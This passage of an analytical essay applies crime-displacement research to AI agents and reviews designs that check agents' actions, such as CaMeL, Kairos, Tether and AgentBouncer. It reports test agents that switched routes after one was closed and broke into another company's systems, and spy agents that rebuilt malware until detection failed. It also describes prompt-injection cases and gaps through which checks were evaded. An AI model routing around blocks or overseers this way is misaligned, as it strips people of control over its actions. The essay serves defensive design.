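For people, the fourth premise fails most often. Guerette argues that opportunity and temptation produce a good deal of crime by themselves. This contradicts some theories of crime, which treat offending as a drive that will find an outlet somewhere, so that blocking one opportunity is pointless. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, and a commuter who can no longer speed on the usual road won't take a slower one to speed there. These people were never looking for a way to offend, whereas career criminals and people who need money for drugs are more likely to keep looking.

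Whether even they switch depends on the fifth premise. That premise needs to be stated more exactly, because an action's benefits can outweigh its drawbacks even when the person has a better use for their time.

### The switching condition

Let b be what the action is worth to the actor, c the full cost of the new path (including effort, money and the risk of punishment), and v the value of the next best thing the actor could do. The actor moves to the new path if

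b − c > v.

It is easy to forget v. Guerette describes a street prostitution market in London where the authorities closed streets and policed the area intensively. Researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had done the work only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up once it became harder and riskier. They could presumably still have found customers elsewhere in the city, but that was no longer better than the alternatives.

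The condition also explains why the same obstacle stops one person and not another. If the old path cost c₀, the actor was gaining b − c₀ − v over the next best option. Rearranging the condition shows that the actor switches to the new path only if its extra cost, c − c₀, is smaller than that gain. The more someone was gaining, the larger the obstacle needed to stop them.

Suppose a thief can buy $400 of goods with a stolen card number. Using a copied card in a shop costs him $50 in effort and risk, so he gains $350. Then the bank introduces a chip that makes the copy useless. Buying online would cost him $120 in effort and risk, leaving a gain of $280. His next best option is a day's work for $100, so he moves online. The chip reduces his gain by $70, but the cardholder loses as much as before.

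Now take the shoplifter, who used to pick up a $6 item at the local supermarket for about $1 of effort and risk. New security makes that impossible. The nearest supermarket without it is half an hour away, which makes the trip cost $10, and the next best option is to go without, worth nothing. Since 6 − 10 = −4, which is less than zero, the theft doesn't happen anywhere. (All of these figures are invented.)

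The bank could still stop the thief with measures that don't involve the chip. It could add a check to online purchases that raises their cost to him above $300, or cancel stolen cards so quickly that the number is worth less than $220.

### Card fraud after the chip

A thief can copy the fixed data on a magnetic stripe onto another card. Chips are much harder to counterfeit, but they protect only purchases made in person with the card. Someone who buys by phone, by post or online gives only the card's details. If the goal is to prevent people from spending a cardholder's money without permission, the chip is a channel safeguard, and it leaves open the channel that the industry calls "card-not-present".

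British banks rolled out chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. The table shows annual losses on British cards. The 2004 figures come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005), and the rest from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*.

| Year | Card-not-present fraud | Counterfeit cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £150.8m | £129.7m |
| 2006 | £212.7m | £98.6m |
| 2007 | £290.5m | £144.3m |
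| 2008 | £328.4m | £169.8m |
| 2009 | £266.4m | £80.9m |
| 2010 | £226.9m | £47.6m |

Remote fraud more than doubled in four years. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2005) reported that it rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, and that APACS, the payments industry's association, believed chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online. But total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million over the same period, so all other kinds together fell by £53.6 million while remote fraud rose by £20.4 million. Even if the entire increase in remote fraud had been displaced from other kinds, it would account for only about 38% of their reduction.

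Counterfeiting later rose, even though chips were supposed to stop it, because the cards still had magnetic stripes. Pinsent Masons describes how criminals used copied cards with stolen PINs in machines abroad that read only the stripe. APACS predicted that this fraud would come under control once the rest of Europe had finished introducing chips, around 2010. Counterfeit losses fell by 72% between 2008 and 2010.

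Remote fraud would probably have grown without chips, because people were buying far more online. Pinsent Masons reports that remote fraud rose 207% between 2001 and 2008, while online transactions rose 415%. Fraud per online transaction therefore fell by about 40%, though the comparison is rough because remote fraud also includes phone and mail orders. Some fraud surely did move, but the totals don't show how much. Losses from all types of fraud were £365.4 million in 2010, down from about £505 million in 2004.

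The United States switched to chip cards about a decade later, and its first official figures suggest that some fraud moved from in-person to remote payments. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Over the same period, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Fraud as a share of all card spending hardly changed, at about 13.5 cents per $100. But remote fraud rose by $400 million more than in-person fraud fell, so displacement can't easily explain all of the increase in remote fraud.

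Over a longer period the pattern is less clear. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City calculated that remote debit card fraud on the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover rose from 14.3 cents per $100 of remote spending in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips were common, and by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Many other countries had seen a surge at this stage of chip adoption. The bank suggests that American companies already had fairly good defenses for online payments, and that thieves had little reason to move because they could still use the magnetic stripe in shops.

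The second explanation fits Hayashi's finding, in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (2025), that the rate of counterfeit fraud on debit cards on the same networks had not declined since the switch. Counterfeit losses on credit and debit cards together did fall in the first year, from $3 billion to $2.6 billion (Federal Reserve, 2018). If a safeguard leaves the old path open, nobody has to look for a new one, so the absence of displacement doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

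The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports that remote purchases accounted for 54.3% of fraud losses on debit cards from the larger American issuers in 2023, and counterfeit cards for 17.5%. It attributes a shift towards remote fraud to chip cards. But almost half of all debit card spending was remote by then, so the remote share of fraud was not much higher than one would expect if fraud simply followed spending. The report also shows total fraud on these cards rising from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, and displacement alone could not produce that increase.

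In some countries, defenders then guarded the path that fraudsters had moved to. The rate of remote fraud at domestic merchants fell by about 30% in Australia between 2017 and 2019, and by 36% in France between 2015 and 2019, according to the Kansas City Fed. Since 2020, European law has also required stronger proof of the payer's identity for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require that proof. Some of this gap may reflect riskier merchants abroad.

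Fraudsters have adapted again, increasingly targeting payments that are exempt from the stronger check or defeating the check by tricking account holders into approving the payment. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because of such tricks. Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all transactions.

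### What happened in other crime-prevention projects

Card fraud is only one kind of crime, and an obvious choice for anyone who wants an example of displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked at situational crime prevention in general, which means measures that change the setting of a crime, such as better locks or identity checks, rather than the offender's character. They started with more than 200 published evaluations and found 102 that had looked for side effects.

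According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, Guerette and Bowers included only studies in English that reported original research and had a quantitative measure of crime. They left out projects that relied mainly on targeted policing. Two reviewers independently read each study and noted every place where it had checked for side effects, and whether the result was consistent with displacement or with its opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls somewhere the project didn't cover, such as the next street.

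Guerette's guide gives the results by what the offenders might have changed:

| What might change | Number of checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette gives two plausible reasons for diffusion. Offenders hear about a project without knowing exactly where it ends, so they avoid more places than they need to. They may also decide that offending is more trouble than it is worth.

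The 26% is the share of checks that found some sign of displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it can't serve as an estimate of m. Estimating m requires the size of the shift, and only 13 of the studies had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to compare that with the project's gains. When crime did move to other places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the project area, so m was typically less than 1 and the projects were still worth doing.

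Several later reviews, published between 2010 and 2014, also found that benefits were at least as likely to spread to neighbouring areas as crime was to move there. These reviews pooled effect sizes instead of counting results, and covered police operations as well as physical measures.

This is good evidence against the belief that crime always moves, but it applies less directly to AI safeguards than the overall figures suggest. Nearly half of the checks looked at place, and these accounted for most of the diffusion. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%. An agent that gives up on a blocked tool and uses the command line has changed its method, and only 49 checks looked at method.

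Evaluators may also have missed some displacement. Guerette points out that offenders can move to another jurisdiction or to offenses that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. A study of chip cards that counted only fraud in local shops would have reported a success. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that many of the studies were designed too weakly to support a confident answer, and advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide.

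Guerette lists three things that make displacement more likely: the offender is strongly motivated, already knows other targets or methods, and has other opportunities nearby. Card fraudsters usually meet all three conditions. They want money, the stolen details they already have will work online, and online shops are always within reach. Guerette says the list is mostly theory that researchers have yet to test, and crimes for money don't always move. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for checks, check fraud fell greatly, and evaluators found no displacement to a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to.

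### What AI changes

AI agents can reduce the work involved in every part of switching paths. The Russian espionage group that stole login tokens for Microsoft's mail service, described in Anthropic's September threat report, also used agents to maintain its malware. Security products block many malicious programs by recognising features of versions they have seen before, so a spy agency used to need skilled people to build a replacement each time a tool was detected. This group's agents monitored whether security products detected its tools, and other agents modified and rebuilt any detected tool until the products no longer recognised it. The human operators mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

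In this case the control depended on what a program looked like, but it was meant to prevent the theft of data from governments and drone makers. Any program that looked different enough could get past it. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude, strengthened its own safeguards and shared its findings with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. It concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but adds that the attackers' advantage holds "at least in theory". That caution seems right, because defenders can automate too. In the switching condition, the agents reduced c for an actor whose b was already very high, and such an actor was always going to look for another path.

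Agents also switch paths without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI closed one route through which agents in its cybersecurity tests had misused an internal service. Within days, agents used another route in the same service and went on to break into systems at Hugging Face.

It would be easy to read malice into this, but persistence is enough to explain a lot of it. Looking for another path takes repeated attempts, so it is worth separating the cost of the search from the cost of using whatever turns up. If each attempt costs k and has a probability p of finding a usable path, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. The actor then does better by searching than by stopping if

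b − c − k/p > v,

where c is now only the cost of using the path. Suppose that a path would be worth $1,000 after the cost of using it, that one attempt in a hundred finds one, and that v is zero. A person whose attempts cost $50 of working time each would expect to spend $5,000, and should give up. An agent whose attempts cost 50 cents would expect to spend $50.

An agent's v may also be close to zero. A person who is stuck can go home, work on something else or tell the boss that the job can't be done. An agent with a single task has nothing else to do, and if its training rewarded only completed tasks, it has learned that stopping earns nothing. If the task has no solution within the rules, every permitted attempt fails, and if the agent keeps varying its approach, only attempts that its designers didn't intend can succeed. The agent can end up making those attempts without calculating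 any of this or wanting to break a rule, because training has made it keep trying.

OpenAI's tests provide some evidence for this explanation. Of the 898 tasks in the test set, 198 (22%) were ones that no model had solved. The agents had improvised a message board where they exchanged notes, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. These two effects are hard to separate, since an agent that can't solve a task will usually work on it for longer, but both fit the explanation.

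Agents also lack some of the limits that keep people from switching. A burglar knows a few neighbourhoods and methods, while a model has been trained on the documentation for a vast number of programs. Cameras on one street can also protect the next street if burglars wrongly believe it has them too. An agent can often find out whether the next path has a check by trying it, so a similar mistaken belief probably won't last long.

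The problem grows with the number of runs. If only one run in a thousand looks for a forbidden path, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent runs does so is about 63%. The runs may also not be independent. Agents can leave notes or working credentials for later ones, as they did on the message board in OpenAI's tests, and then only the first agent has to search for the path.

Blocked agents don't necessarily switch to another path. The models in OpenAI's tests were running without the safeguards and instructions that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that, on the same kind of task, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. These controls seem to act on the fourth premise, by making the agent much less likely to look for another path, even though they don't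 close any. Developers could also raise v directly, by rewarding an agent that stops and reports that a task can't be done as specified.

AI changes less about the people who misuse it. Someone who asks a chatbot for something harmful out of curiosity will often give up after a refusal, much like the casual shoplifter, but a spy agency won't. A single estimate of m for "AI misuse" would average over both and be wrong for each.

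### When to expect rerouting

Blocked activity can move to another path only if the first condition below is true. Each of the other conditions makes a move more likely, and if most of them are true, a defender should plan on the activity moving. If only the first is true, much of the activity will probably stop.

- **Another path leads to the same result.** It has to serve the actor's purpose, which may be narrower or broader than the defender assumes. A thief who wants money doesn't care whether the purchase happens in a shop.
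- **The actor already has what the path requires.** Stolen card details work online, and an agent's credential may work on interfaces that its own tools never use.
- **The path is easy to find.** The provider may have documented it, or an earlier user may have left directions.
- **A failed attempt costs almost nothing.** It triggers no alarm, ban or fee, so the actor can try again immediately.
- **The actor gains little by stopping.** This applies to a professional thief, and also to an agent that has an unsolvable task and no accepted way to say so.
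- **The reward is still there.** The safeguard has made the action harder on one path without making it any less valuable.
- **One discovery can serve many actors.** Criminals sell working methods, and agents in a shared workspace can pass them on.
- **Nobody watches the other paths.** The defender sees activity fall on the guarded path, concludes that the safeguard worked, and has no figures that would show where the rest went.

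## How a check at the action works

If every path to an action passes through the same check, blocked activity can't switch to another path to avoid it. Besides refusing requests that look dangerous, the check must establish what each request would do and whose authority it relies on, and ensure that nothing changes between the decision and the effect.

### From request to effect

The procedure begins when an agent proposes an action, usually by making a tool call. The program that contains the check intercepts the request and describes its effect. It compares the effect with a policy and with the request's *provenance*, meaning where the values in it came from. A request to email a report to an address the user typed is ordinary, but the same request may be a prompt injection if the address came from a stranger's web page. The program then allows the action, refuses it, holds it until there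 is more evidence, or sends it to a person, and it records what happened. In outline:

```
when caller c sends request r:
    a = the effect r would have, written out in full and frozen
    d = decide(a, policy, whom c acts for, where the values in a came from)

    if d is HOLD: keep the effect back, gather evidence, decide again
    if d is ASK:  get a person's answer, valid for a and nothing else
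    if there is still no clear answer: d = REFUSE

    record a, d and the reason
    if d is ALLOW: carry out a and record the result
    otherwise:     tell c that the action did not happen
```

The first step needs software that can interpret requests to the service being called. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, call this software a connector. It identifies the agent, the operation, and the records and fields involved in a tool call, so that a rule can refer to "update this issue" whatever the tool's format. If the connector doesn't recognise an operation, no rule can apply to it, and the check has to refuse it.

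Freezing the description keeps the request from changing after the check approves it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that a common standard for tying a token to its holder covers a request's address and method, but not its body or the tool's arguments. The program has to carry out exactly the version it authorized, because approval of one version does not cover another.

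The program that enforces the check should produce the record because, as Silverlock notes, an attacker who can influence an agent's actions through text can also influence the agent's account of them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a check on tool calls, signs each record and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. Recording the request itself also helps. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) deliberately introduced faults into a system of checks, and some of these faults dropped an argument from the request. In 97 of 217 such cases, the decision did not change, and only the recorded request revealed the fault.

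### Where the check can sit

The check can sit at several points between the agent and the effect, and the choice determines what information it has.

| Position | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call, in the harness | The tool's name and arguments, and often the user's task | What a script or tool does once it is running, and anything outside the harness |
| A proxy in front of the data service | Complete requests and responses that pass through it | Requests that reach the service another way |
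| The operating system | File, process and network operations by any program it monitors | The purpose of an operation, and actions on other machines |
| The service that carries out the effect | Every request for the effect, from any program or person | The user's task and the text that prompted the request |

In general, a check closer to the effect covers more paths but has less context. A check in the kernel can detect that a program is deleting a file, but it may not be able to tell whether the user asked for that. Toyoda and colleagues point out that its records also include events from unrelated programs.

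AEGIS checks an agent's tool calls by searching their arguments for 22 patterns associated with attacks and applying the company's rules. It can suspend the agent while a person decides. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing an "or" that resembled an attack. Yuan and colleagues drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques, so the result is weak evidence that AEGIS would block new ones. AEGIS also doesn't cover calls made outside the client software it is attached to.

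Silverlock recommends checking both tool calls and network traffic. The harness can distinguish reading from updating, but its checks do little if a script can open its own internet connection. A network control can cover that connection, though it may detect only the destination.

Another problem with using several checks is that they all have to apply the policy in the same way. Shaw tested this on a system he had built, with one policy enforced at four points: inside the agent's process, at a gateway to its tools, at a web proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In 1,865 comparisons, every decision matched wherever the point could carry the information the case required. On one laptop, the median decision time ranged from 39.5 milliseconds inside the process to 91.8 milliseconds at the gateway.

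The one exception was a request for 10³⁰ results from a search tool that the policy limited to 100. Three of the four points refused it, but the hook couldn't convert such a large number, so it never consulted the policy. The system's default setting for such failures let the call continue, and the only trace was a higher count of missing records. An agent could avoid the whole policy by writing one large number. The pseudocode's last line before the record would have prevented this, because it refuses when there is no clear answer.

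The hook also couldn't handle 77% of the cases that the policy could decide. Most of these failures came from the test setup, but about 21% of the cases remain after excluding those.

### How to decide whether an action is allowed

Five recent designs use different evidence to decide whether to allow an action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the user's request to determine what an agent may do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how this works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A separate model processes untrusted text, and ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.

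Suppose the user asks the agent to send meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never read them. It could still change the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these labels at each tool call. (CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they are records about data, unlike the capabilities that Hardy wanted for his compiler.)

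The labels matter a great deal. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack. In one failure without policies, the planning model was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so it wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of its tools. The attacker's text didn't alter this plan, which was already to do whatever the file said.

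Millstone and colleagues, at the data company Redpanda, take the rules from the data's owner instead of from each request. Their design puts a proxy between the agent's tools and the service. The owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a policy for a particular agent can only narrow it. The proxy can refuse a request, hold it for approval, or reduce it, for example by limiting which records it covers. It can also remove secrets from the response before the agent reads it. An agent that never receives a password can't leak it through a path the proxy doesn't cover.

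Sometimes the evidence needed for a decision doesn't exist yet. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) give the example of an online guide that tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The script could be an attack, but many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing all of them would break ordinary work.

Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that request, and Kairos then discards the script and the other temporary changes that depend on it, so the script never enters the real project.

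The policy applies three rules to each effect:

- refuse it if a rule explicitly forbids it;
- release it if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or command, came from a trusted source, and its data may go to that destination;
- hold it otherwise.

A person or another model later decides the held cases, but can't overturn a refusal. Kairos can hold a file change, or a message whose reply the agent doesn't need. If the agent needs the reply before it can continue, such as when it fetches a web page, the decision has to come first.

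Shell commands are hard to check because their text may not reveal what they do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and holds its network requests. It then infers what the command did and keeps the changes only if the policy permits everything observed.

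Tether also tracks sensitive data as it moves between files. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, which a list of permitted commands couldn't do because the two commands are identical.

The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the policy used in its tests keeps secret data from leaving the machine. The proof assumes that Tether has correctly inferred each action from the system calls. An AI attacker that tried to get past early versions exposed gaps in this inference, such as a way of giving one file two names that Tether had missed. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

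*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts individual system calls before they take effect. A prepared list and a store of earlier decisions handle almost all of them. A model decides the rest, about 8 of 28,000 per coding task, by judging whether each call is safe and whether the task needs it. In one test, a tool advertised as a checker for code changes also tried to delete a system password file. The tool call looked harmless, but AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. An older monitor that reacted after each event also identified the deletion and killed the program, but the file was already gone.

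### What the designs stopped and what they cost

The designs were evaluated on different tests, so the table isn't a ranking. Only CaMeL and Kairos share a test, AgentDojo, which has simulated office and personal tasks with 629 prompt injection cases. Both sets of results come from Hempel and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Design | Test | Attacks or violations | Useful work | Added time or computing |
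|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Success fell from 47.0% to 0.2% | Tasks completed fell from 82.7% to 38.0% | About 2.8 times the input and 2.7 times the output |
| Policy proxy | 71 tasks on simulated business software | Trials with a violation fell from 57.6% to 0.2% | Tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9% | No extra model calls; delay not measured |
| Kairos | AgentDojo | Success fell from 47.0% to 2.7% | Tasks completed went from 82.7% to 85.1% | 17.7% more tokens; about 2 ms per file operation |
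| Tether | Replays from two coding-agent benchmarks | Blocked all 344 attacks it could trace | Blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | Slower, by an unreported amount |
| AgentBouncer | 340 attacks during coding tasks | Success fell from 99.4% to 10.6% | Tasks completed went from 71.5% to 72.9% | 47 seconds per task |

The small gains for Kairos and AgentBouncer are probably noise. A stricter version of Kairos, which refuses everything the policy can't approve, completed only 42.7% of tasks, not much more than CaMeL, and was not measurably safer than Kairos itself. Much of CaMeL's drop in task completion may therefore come from refusing uncertain actions outright.

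Without its model, AgentBouncer shows the same effect more sharply. Its fixed rules stopped all 340 attacks, but they also refused ordinary code changes, so the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks. Adding a model recovered the useful work but let about a tenth of the attacks through. Most of those were ambiguous steps, such as reading a sensitive file without then using it.

A model that reads an attacker's text can also be manipulated by it. In another test, with a different agent, attackers who adapted to Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% when there was no defense. The attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. On a set of open-ended tasks, Kairos also lowered the share that agents completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, mainly because later steps depended on effects that it was still holding. Hempel and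 colleagues ran each configuration once.

AgentDojo's tools are simulated in memory, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos through an adapter. The results are good evidence about Kairos's decisions, but they don't show whether it catches every effect that leaves a real machine. The researchers measured the delay for file and network operations separately.

The fall in completed work with the policy proxy overstates the loss, because the scoring counted each refusal as unfinished work. In 12 of the 71 tasks (17%), the agent was asked to do something that the policy denied or held. The share of trials that finished permitted work without a violation rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Some of the loss was real, since agents completed 71.7% of the tasks in which the proxy reduced the request or response.

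In the same experiment, prompt rules affected what the agents wrote much more than what they did. Six rules about handling data cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but cut forbidden changes to the business software only from 8.1% to 5.5%. Adding the proxy cut the forbidden changes to zero. It couldn't stop agents from guessing, however, and in four trials they worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the usual address pattern.

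Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. The score excludes background programs, database operations, and harm that depends on meaning, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by trying drafts on benchmark runs, so it may do less well on new ones. By comparison, Claude Code's model-based monitor, with its default settings, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether currently handles database operations with a stricter policy that blocks the connection altogether. That would protect the invented company's database from a coding agent, but it would also prevent the agent from querying it.

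All of these designs assume that something else closes the paths around them:

- **CaMeL** covers tools called through its own software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that such guarantees require a suitably confined agent, and that CaMeL's labels can miss some ways in which untrusted data affects a value.
- **The policy proxy** covers traffic that passes through it, and Millstone and colleagues explicitly leave other paths out of scope.
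- **Kairos** assumes that its file, network and terminal channels are the agent's only ways out. If so, no effect leaves without a decision, even if the agent is hostile. Its decisions about provenance also assume that the agent doesn't disguise values.
- **Tether** relies on the operating system and its isolation, and blocks some ways of moving data that it can't trace.
- **AgentBouncer** trusts the kernel and installed system programs. It sends network traffic through a proxy, but for some connections the model can judge only the destination.

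Kairos comes closest to a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because the isolated machine forces effects to pass through the check. But none of the five would normally cover an administrator's click in a web console, so the service still needs to check that action.

### An approval for one action

A code entered at a bank login usually covers the whole session. But for remote electronic payments, a European Commission regulation published in 2018 generally requires the bank to show the customer the amount and the payee, and to make the authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code stops being valid.

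One way to do this is to calculate the code as

code = f(key, amount, payee, one-time number),

where f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the secret key. Suppose malicious software in a customer's browser changes a payment of €80 to the landlord into one of €8,000 to a thief. If the bank relies on the login, the altered payment arrives in a valid session and may go through. With a bound code, the bank calculates what the code should be for €8,000 and the thief, finds that it doesn't match, and refuses. The software could request a new code, but then the customer's phone would show the thief's name and the larger amount. The one-time number also prevents anyone from using the landlord's code twice. (None of this helps a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to approve the real details.)

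An approval for an agent can work the same way. Redpanda's production version of the policy proxy ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact request, the person who decided, and the version of the policy, though the published experiments didn't test this. *Agenra*, a language for writing agents' permissions (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), also limits each approval to one attempt. If a person approves an email containing a summary, the agent can't edit the summary and send it under the same approval. It also can't retry under that approval after an error, because Agenra uses up the approval before the email tool runs. This is inconvenient when the first attempt failed, but it prevents a second email when the first was sent and only the confirmation was lost.

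Limits on the number of actions need similar precision. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent is allowed to delete A once and B once. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, the system may count that deletion against the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't finish its work by deleting B, but it could delete A a second time.

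A harness loses these benefits if it offers a single approval for all deletions in the rest of a session. The approval then becomes something like a login code again, because it covers whatever is deleted next.

### The company database again

The invented company could delete its customer database in four ways, and a filter on the chat assistant covered only one. Now suppose its cloud provider changes the routine that removes databases, so that a request starts the following process:

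1. The provider freezes the request and records which database it names and who asked.
2. It sends the details to two administrators' phones, and one of them has to approve with a key stored on the phone. Agents have no access to these keys, and nobody can approve their own request.
3. After approval, the provider takes the database offline but keeps it for seven days, during which either administrator can restore it.
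4. A separate copy remains for 30 days. The company's ordinary credentials can't delete it.

All four paths now lead to the same process:

- **The chat assistant makes a tool call.** Its request waits for approval, even if the prompt filter missed it. If the assistant misunderstood an employee who wanted to delete one customer's record, the administrator's phone shows the name of the whole database.
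- **A coding agent types a command.** Even a token with full permissions, like the one at PocketOS, only lets it ask for the deletion, because the token doesn't contain an administrator's key.
- **A program calls the provider's interface.** It gets a reply that the deletion is pending. Older programs may expect the database to disappear immediately, so the company will probably have to change some of them.
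- **An administrator clicks the button in the console.** The other administrator has to approve. This also covers an agent that has taken control of the first administrator's browser.

The process also covers the scheduling tool that somebody connected later.

The three protections fail in different ways. Suppose an administrator approves 5% of mistaken requests, 10% of those deletions go unnoticed for seven days, and the remaining copy can't be restored in 2% of those cases. If people always notice within 30 days, the company permanently loses its data in 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02, or one in 10,000, of the mistaken requests. These figures are made up, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. They may not be, because an administrator is most likely to approve deleting a database that seems unused, and people are also slowest to notice when such a database is missing.

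The delay and the copy protect the data, but only the approval prevents an interruption. The provider could instead keep the database running during the seven days, which would avoid the interruption but make a mistake harder to notice. Taking the database offline first seems better when people mean to delete it, because someone who still needs it will complain while it is easy to restore.

The provider also has to require the same approval for shortening the delay, adding an approver or deleting the project that contains the database. Otherwise, an agent could use any of these changes to get around the check, as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara could by changing who may read a file.

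A company may routinely create and delete dozens of test databases a day, and as Silverlock warns, people who have to approve everything begin to click without reading. The provider could let the company mark a database as temporary when creating it, and delete such databases without asking. Adding the mark later should require approval, because otherwise an agent could mark the customer database as temporary and then delete it.

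## Why the action itself is hard to define

The approval process in that example keeps anyone from removing the database without a second person's consent, but the company wants to protect the customer records inside it. A program could overwrite every record with blanks, or set them all to expire, and the database would still be there. Neither request goes to the routine that removes databases, so neither reaches an administrator's phone for approval. If the action to prevent is the loss of the records, the approval process is another channel safeguard, though it covers far more paths than the chat filter.

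Someone has to describe an action before software can check for it, and the harm may not fit the description. This objection is more serious than complaints about speed or convenience because it applies even to a check that works without error.

### Names, operations and states

A rule can describe an action by its name, by the operation that the software performs, or by the state that results.

| Rule on | Example | What it can miss | What it costs |
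|---|---|---|---|
| A name | Refuse the tool called "delete" | Any other tool with the same effect | Very little to run, but someone has to update it for each new tool |
| An operation | Hold anything that erases stored records | Operations that the software misreads, and harm done by permitted ones | Software that can work out what each request does, and many exceptions |
| A resulting state | Hold any change that would leave fewer than 99% of yesterday's records | Records that remain but are wrong | A trusted copy to compare with, and some delay |

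Rules based on names are popular because anyone can write one in a minute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of the company's coding agent had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule names a single program, but that program runs whatever code it receives, so the rule permits nearly everything.

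To enforce a rule about operations, software has to translate each command into its effects. Tether, the monitor that tries out commands in a disposable copy of the file system, describes these effects with 11 operations, such as read, copy and upload. It treats renaming a file as copying it and then deleting the original, so a rule about deletion also covers renaming. Writing the policy takes most of the effort. Sistla and colleagues repeatedly revised theirs with help from a language model and ended up with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. They note that the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux.

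Rules on states cover the most paths. The 99% rule in the table would hold a mass deletion from any of the company's programs, including one that nobody has connected yet. It would miss overwriting, since the number of records stays the same. The company could compare the contents instead. Suppose it has 100,000 records and its staff properly update 3,000 of them a day. A rule that holds changes once 1% of the records differ from yesterday's would interrupt the staff every day. A 5% limit would not interrupt them, but a faulty agent could ruin about 2,000 records, in addition to the staff's 3,000 updates, before reaching it. (These figures are invented.) A state rule also has to run before the effect is final. A provider can test a change on a copy of a database, but there is no copy of a customer's inbox on which to test an email.

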